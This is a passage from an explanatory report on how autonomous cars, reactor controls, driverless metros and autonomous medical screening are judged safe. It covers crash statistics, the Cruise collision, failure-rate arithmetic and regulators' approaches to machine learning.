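The data also come mostly from the operators. Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, and no other company publishes enough data for the same comparison. The operators also write the crash descriptions, which Jang used a language model to read and identify which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Human readers may be less easily misled, but they were reading the same kind of text. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless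 cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but wants better federal data before the fleets grow much larger.

Aviation regulators would probably object most to Waymo's pooling of results from every software version it has used, which road researchers treat as normal. If a new version were twice as dangerous as the last, several million good miles from older versions would hide the difference for a while. Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether each release is safe enough, and checks that process afterwards against the crash record. In aviation, the evidence for each version has to come before it flies.

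### The Cruise collision

Crash rates are also a poor measure of how a system behaves once something has gone wrong. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars moved off while a pedestrian was still crossing against her signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked hard but struck her and stopped on top of her.

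The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to clear the lane. The car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It would have done her no further harm if it had stayed where it was. She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software did not keep track of them. The engineers concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something was wrong and not have driven on without checking.

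Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback, but here it caused injuries because it depended on the same mistaken picture of the scene as the rest of the system. A run-time monitor in an aircraft has the same weakness if it shares sensors with the network it checks.

Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. It later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

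This crash would appear in a table of crash rates as a single serious injury in a collision that another driver started. Teoh and colleagues nevertheless count it as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down a company's programme. The other was the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. He has a point about crash rates. But people also judge a driver by whether it does something no sensible person would do, and regulators need the operator to tell them when it has.

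### Safer than which driver?

"Safer than a human" sounds like a single threshold, but the average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2 per cent of all miles and cause 30 per cent of fatal crashes. The rate for everyone else is then

0.70 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.71

of the average. A car that was 20 per cent safer than average would be about 12 per cent more dangerous than a sober driver. Someone who would otherwise ride with a drunk should still take it, while a careful driver would be better off at the wheel. Britain's "careful and competent" standard rules such a car out. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is large enough to pass either test on the roads where it operates.

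Deaths are harder to assess because they are rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016, in a report for the research organisation RAND, how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than people. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula that also gives aviation's testing times, the fleet needs

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

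without a death for 95 per cent confidence.

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but its record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car hit and killed him before its driver fled. By that account the Waymo did little wrong, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human figure also includes deaths that the driver could not have prevented. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

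The number of miles needed also depends on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is twice the RAND figure, partly because it includes both drivers in a fatal crash between two cars. Against that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

### Why the road and air figures don't compare

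At an average speed of 30 mph, the RAND rate becomes

1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × 30 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or about three deaths in 10 million hours of driving. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion, so it looks as though regulators hold aircraft to a standard 300 times stricter.

The two numbers measure different things. The road figure includes deaths from all causes, such as drunk driving and ice. The aviation figure covers only one of the hundred failure conditions assumed on each aircraft. Together, the hundred could cause one severe accident in 10 million hours, which reduces the apparent gap from a factor of 300 to a factor of three. The nearest equivalent to the road figure is the rate of severe airliner accidents from all causes. That was about one in a million hours at the time, higher than today's rate of deaths per hour of driving.

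Even that comparison is crude, because it compares accidents that could each kill 200 people with individual deaths, and because an airliner travels perhaps 15 times as far in an hour as a car. Airlines have also become much safer since the 1960s. And the road rate is based on past records, whereas a manufacturer must show by analysis that an aircraft meets the aviation limit before it carries passengers.

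The two industries do differ, however, in what they can test. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. At the same pace and an average speed of 30 mph, its fleet would take about 450 years to log the 3 billion failure-free hours that a level A function would need.

Judging aircraft against human pilots instead would not shorten the wait by much. Suppose airline crews have one fatal accident in 5 million flights. A manufacturer would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that its system was no worse, and a hundred airliners making four flights a day each would take just over a century to complete that many.

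## Nuclear plants, railways and medicine

Waymo's cars drive enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The worst nuclear accidents are too rare for such a comparison. Even so, reactors have systems that shut them down without waiting for an operator, and some metro trains run with no staff on board. Neither of these is machine-learned, but in medicine one machine-learned system can detect an eye disease without a doctor looking at the images.

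### Shutting down a reactor

A reactor protection system measures things such as pressure, temperature and the strength of the chain reaction, and shuts the reactor down when one of them crosses a fixed limit. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system cuts power to the magnets. The rods drop into the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The rods also drop if the magnets lose power for any other reason.

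Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand, but designers don't depend on them to do it in time. A British rule of thumb is that equipment should handle the first 30 minutes of an accident by itself, which gives operators time to work out what has happened. The core still needs cooling for days after shutdown. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power produces about 200 megawatts just after the rods drop.

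The shutdown logic is simple enough for a person to check. A typical design has four pressure sensors and shuts the reactor down when any two of them read above the limit. The reactor therefore keeps running if one sensor wrongly reads high, and it can still shut down when needed if two wrongly read low.

Four copies of one program would share its mistakes, so designers also use diversity, meaning different technologies for the same job. At Sizewell B in England, the main protection system runs on software, while a second system uses hard-wired magnetic logic.

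Engineers rate these systems by how often they fail when the reactor needs them. British practice is to credit a single software-based system with no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and the hard-wired system fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two systems fail independently, both fail together

1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times per year,

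or once in 10 million years. Testers can check the software's share of this. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, provided the simulations resemble real accidents. A level A function in an aircraft would need 3 billion hours.

A neural network might pass the same test but would offer little benefit, because comparing a pressure with a limit requires no training data.

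### What nuclear regulators want from AI

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the system has. It gives AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as an example of the most demanding uses, where the stakes are high and people have too little time to check the output. In such cases, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to contain its failures.

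The regulators write that nobody has a method for calculating the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't provide much assurance. They suggest relying instead on the design around the component. Conventional equipment could restrict the AI's output to a safe range, much as run-time assurance does in aircraft. They also recommend using the simplest technology that can do the job, which may mean leaving AI out.

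An AI system can make a plant less safe even if it doesn't control any equipment. The regulators describe one that analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on the turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, the reactor shuts down with it, and the protection system has to act more often. In the example above, ten shutdowns a year instead of one would make a joint failure ten times as likely.

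They are also concerned about how operators would respond. Operators in a conventional plant can memorise its logic circuits and recognise when one malfunctions. With a network whose workings they can't see, they may second-guess every recommendation or stop checking.

None of this is a ban, and the joint paper is not binding. The NRC, the US regulator, reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in October 2024 that they could generally accommodate AI. The FAA takes a similar view of learned AI. The three nuclear regulators doubt that AI-specific nuclear standards will arrive soon.

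### A learned model adjusts a reactor

A trained model has nevertheless controlled a reactor's power, at least on a small scale. Purdue University's PUR-1, a low-power research reactor built in 1962, switched to digital control in 2019. In May 2025 it was the only facility with a US licence for a fully digital safety and control system, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025).

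Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how researchers in Idaho first used a conventional control loop to adjust a research reactor in Indiana remotely. They then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small changes in power, and nobody on site moved the rods by hand.

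The reactor's own safety controls could override the model throughout the test. The test therefore showed that a learned model could make fine adjustments with an independent protection system in place, but not that it could handle an accident. The laboratory's announcement gives no figures for how long the model ran or how accurately it held the power.

POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports that the laboratory is also working with the chipmaker Nvidia to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

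In commercial plants, AI mostly handles paperwork. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA, an assistant that helps staff search large collections of documents and was launched across the US industry in August. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article saying that NIVA and a rival product "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". No learned system appears to have approval to control a commercial US reactor.

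Designers can reduce the need for operators without using AI. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that new US rules recognise "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants that can meet the safety criteria in an accident without human action. These plants can use operators with a general licence instead of an individual one. If natural circulation cools the core, for example, neither an operator nor software has to start a pump.

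### Trains with nobody on board

Railways, like the car industry, describe automation by who does each task. *Goal-setting Principles*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, uses the international grades of automation, which run from 0 to 4.

| Grade | Name | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On-sight | Does not control the train | Drive by looking ahead, as on a street tram |
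| 1 | Non-automated | Brakes if the train goes too fast or passes a red signal | Drive |
| 2 | Semi-automated | Also accelerates and brakes between stations | Watch the track, close the doors and start the train |
| 3 | Driverless | Also starts the train and guards against hazards on the track | An attendant on board may close the doors and handles emergencies |
| 4 | Unattended | Runs the train without staff on board | Supervise from a control room |

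Unattended metros have run for more than 30 years, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges*. Railway News' *What is Automatic Train Operation* (2025) puts the total length of such lines at more than 1,000 km. One is Line 4 in Paris, an old line that ran trains with drivers until its operator converted it.

On these lines, automatic train operation does the driving and a separate system, automatic train protection, enforces safety. The protection system works out how much track ahead is clear, then limits the speed so that the train can stop in that distance. A train at 72 km/h covers 20 metres per second. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs

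20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 metres.

With only 50 metres of clear track ahead, the highest safe speed is

√(2 × 1 × 50) = 10 metres per second,

or 36 km/h. A real system also allows for reaction time, slippery rails and errors in the train's measured position. If the train exceeds the limit, the protection system applies the brakes, whatever the driving software commands.

The strictest grade for such safety functions, safety integrity level 4, permits a dangerous failure rate of between one in a billion and one in 100 million per hour for each function. The stricter end of that range equals aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. On a line with 50 trains that each run 18 hours a day, or about 330,000 hours a year in total, a function at the looser end would fail dangerously about once in 300 years across the whole line. As with design assurance levels, a higher safety integrity level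 also requires more rigorous software development.

The driving software can meet a lower level because the protection system catches its dangerous errors. So a railway could in principle use a neural network to save energy or smooth the ride without proving the network to level 4.

Written rules are enough for an unattended metro because its design prevents most unexpected events. Tunnels and fences keep people and vehicles away, and many lines have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped. Track equipment or the trains themselves report where each train is, so the system doesn't have to recognise trains in a camera image. If the system loses track of a train, it can usually stop the traffic around that train.

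Stopping the train is not always enough, because staff may have to rescue passengers from a fire or a long breakdown in a tunnel. The operator therefore still needs people who can reach the train. Researchers writing for the Community of Metros found that some operators put attendants on every train of a line that could run unattended, for reasons other than driving.

### Obstacles on an open line

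A main line has level crossings, fallen trees and people who climb over fences. Braking distances are also much longer. At 160 km/h, or 44.4 metres per second, a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs

44.4² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,400 metres.

A train driver who sees a car on the track 500 metres ahead and brakes at once will still hit it at almost 130 km/h. Main-line safety therefore depends mostly on signals, fences and protected crossings, and much less on the driver's eyesight.

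A railway could argue that a learned obstacle detector only has to do as well as a driver, who can't prevent many of these collisions anyway. But drivers also notice damaged track, hear unusual noises and warn other trains. A detector that replaced them would need to do those tasks too, or the railway would have to show that something else did.

False alarms matter too. A detector that checks ten images a second for 18 hours a day processes 648,000 images daily. One false alarm per million images would cause an unnecessary emergency stop on each train about every day and a half, unless the software compared several images before braking.

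German companies have tested learned perception on ordinary railways. In the Sensors4Rail project, Deutsche Bahn and its partners fitted a Hamburg suburban train with cameras, radar and laser sensors to detect objects and locate the train. A later Siemens-led project, safe.trAIn, studied how to prove that AI is safe enough for a driverless regional train. Neither project authorised a learned system to replace the driver in regular passenger service.

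Trains can also run without drivers on long lines in the open if the surroundings are quiet enough. The mining company Rio Tinto has used driverless freight trains in Western Australia since 2018. They run on the company's own railway through a remote region, with equipment to protect the level crossings.

### An eye diagnosis without a doctor

Medicine has gone further with machine learning because the acceptable error rate depends on what happens after an error. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Early treatment helps, but fewer than half of patients in the United States have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

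*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR at ten primary-care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. Clinic staff with four hours of training photographed each patient's retinas. One algorithm checked the quality of the images, and if they were good enough, a second looked for signs of disease. Most of its lesion detectors were neural networks, and another trained model combined their results. The developers froze the complete system before the trial.

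The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. They used blood-sugar levels to recruit extra patients who were more likely to have it. Specialist photographers also took wider, three-dimensional photographs of each patient's eyes and scans of the retina, and an expert reading centre graded them. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease according to the centre's grading of the photographs.

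| Reading centre's finding | System detected disease | System did not detect disease |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| No disease or mild disease (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity 90.7 per cent, above the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the company had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

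An almost identical version had achieved 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and a more demanding reference standard. A runway detector could also perform worse in service than on its test images, so good results on those images are not enough to justify approving it.

For 33 patients the system reported that the images were not good enough, and ten of those patients had more than mild disease. A clinic can refer such patients to a specialist, but the decision can't wait in the same way when an aircraft needs to land.

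In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. The system is autonomous in a narrow sense. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, it decides who should see a specialist without a doctor reviewing the images at that point, but it does not make the final diagnosis. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional.

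Other companies have followed. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker.

### Why one error in ten is acceptable

If clinics screen 1,000 patients with IDx-DR and 240 have more than mild disease, roughly the proportion in the trial, the system will miss about 31 of them and refer about 71 others unnecessarily. That error rate, about 10%, would be unacceptable in flight control.

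The patients with an unnecessary referral lose some time and may worry, but a specialist examines them before any treatment. The 31 missed cases matter more. The disease usually develops slowly, though, and the system caught all 16 patients in the trial with its most advanced form. A patient whom it misses can have another test a year later. If the two results were independent, only

0.128² ≈ 1.6 per cent

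of sick patients would slip through both times. In practice, whatever misled the system the first time may mislead it again.

The benefit also depends on what would happen without the system. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye doctors using a standard examination detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases. If half of the 240 sick patients see eye doctors who detect 73 per cent of cases, the doctors find about 88. If screening during ordinary clinic visits reaches 90 per cent of the patients, IDx-DR finds about 188. This gain assumes that patients who skipped the eye doctor before will go when the system refers them. If half of them still don't go, much of the benefit disappears.

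The system also screens for only one disease. In the trial it did not flag 13 patients with other signs of retinal damage, some of whom may have needed follow-up. A clinic that treated a negative result as a full eye examination could leave such patients worse off.

### Changing a medical model after approval

The FDA normally requires a new review when a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. When the maker of IDx-DR developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, it ran another trial at eight clinics in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The new camera took one image per eye instead of two and covered less of the retina, so the earlier results could not be assumed to apply. The FDA advised on the trial's design.

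Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get FDA approval for some changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks the changes might introduce. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another application. An eye-screening company might get permission to retrain its model on images from more clinics, as long as the new version matches the old one's sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of test images.

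This lets companies release frozen versions faster, but it does not let them change whatever they like. The method suits eye screening because tests on a few thousand patients can reveal a meaningful drop in performance. For a level A network in an aircraft, the testing would take far too long.

### Surgery and insulin

In surgery, people keep much closer control. With the most common surgical robots, the surgeon directs every movement of the instruments. Approved machine-learning systems mainly interpret images. For instance, they mark possible growths during a bowel examination, and a doctor decides what to remove.

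In 2025 a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a learned system had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human help. Dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and eight successes rule out only failure rates above about 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. No learned system appears to have FDA authorisation to operate on a patient by itself.

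Automated insulin pumps have more authority. They read a glucose sensor, typically every five minutes, and adjust the dose. Most use formulas that engineers wrote. The iLet pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with the user's body weight and then adapts its doses to glucose readings. It therefore changes during use, but only within an algorithm that its designers fixed beforehand.

Too much insulin can kill, so pumps limit the dose and reduce or stop it when glucose falls. Alarms also prompt the user to act. Insulin takes effect over minutes to hours, so the user usually has time to eat some sugar or disconnect the pump. A user who sleeps through the alarm has less protection.

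### Comparing the three cases

| | Reactor protection | Unattended metro | Eye screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A plant with known physics and fixed limits | A closed track with few outside hazards | Clinics with varied patients and image quality |
| Time to intervene | Seconds for shutdown, so equipment acts alone; operators have longer to manage cooling | Seconds to brake, so equipment acts alone; staff have longer to reach passengers | Usually weeks or months |
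| Safe state | Shut down and cooled | Stopped, then evacuated if necessary | Referral to a specialist |
| Required evidence | Failure analysis, tests, and independent and diverse backups | Failure analysis and software development to safety integrity level 4 | A clinical trial of the frozen system against expert grading |
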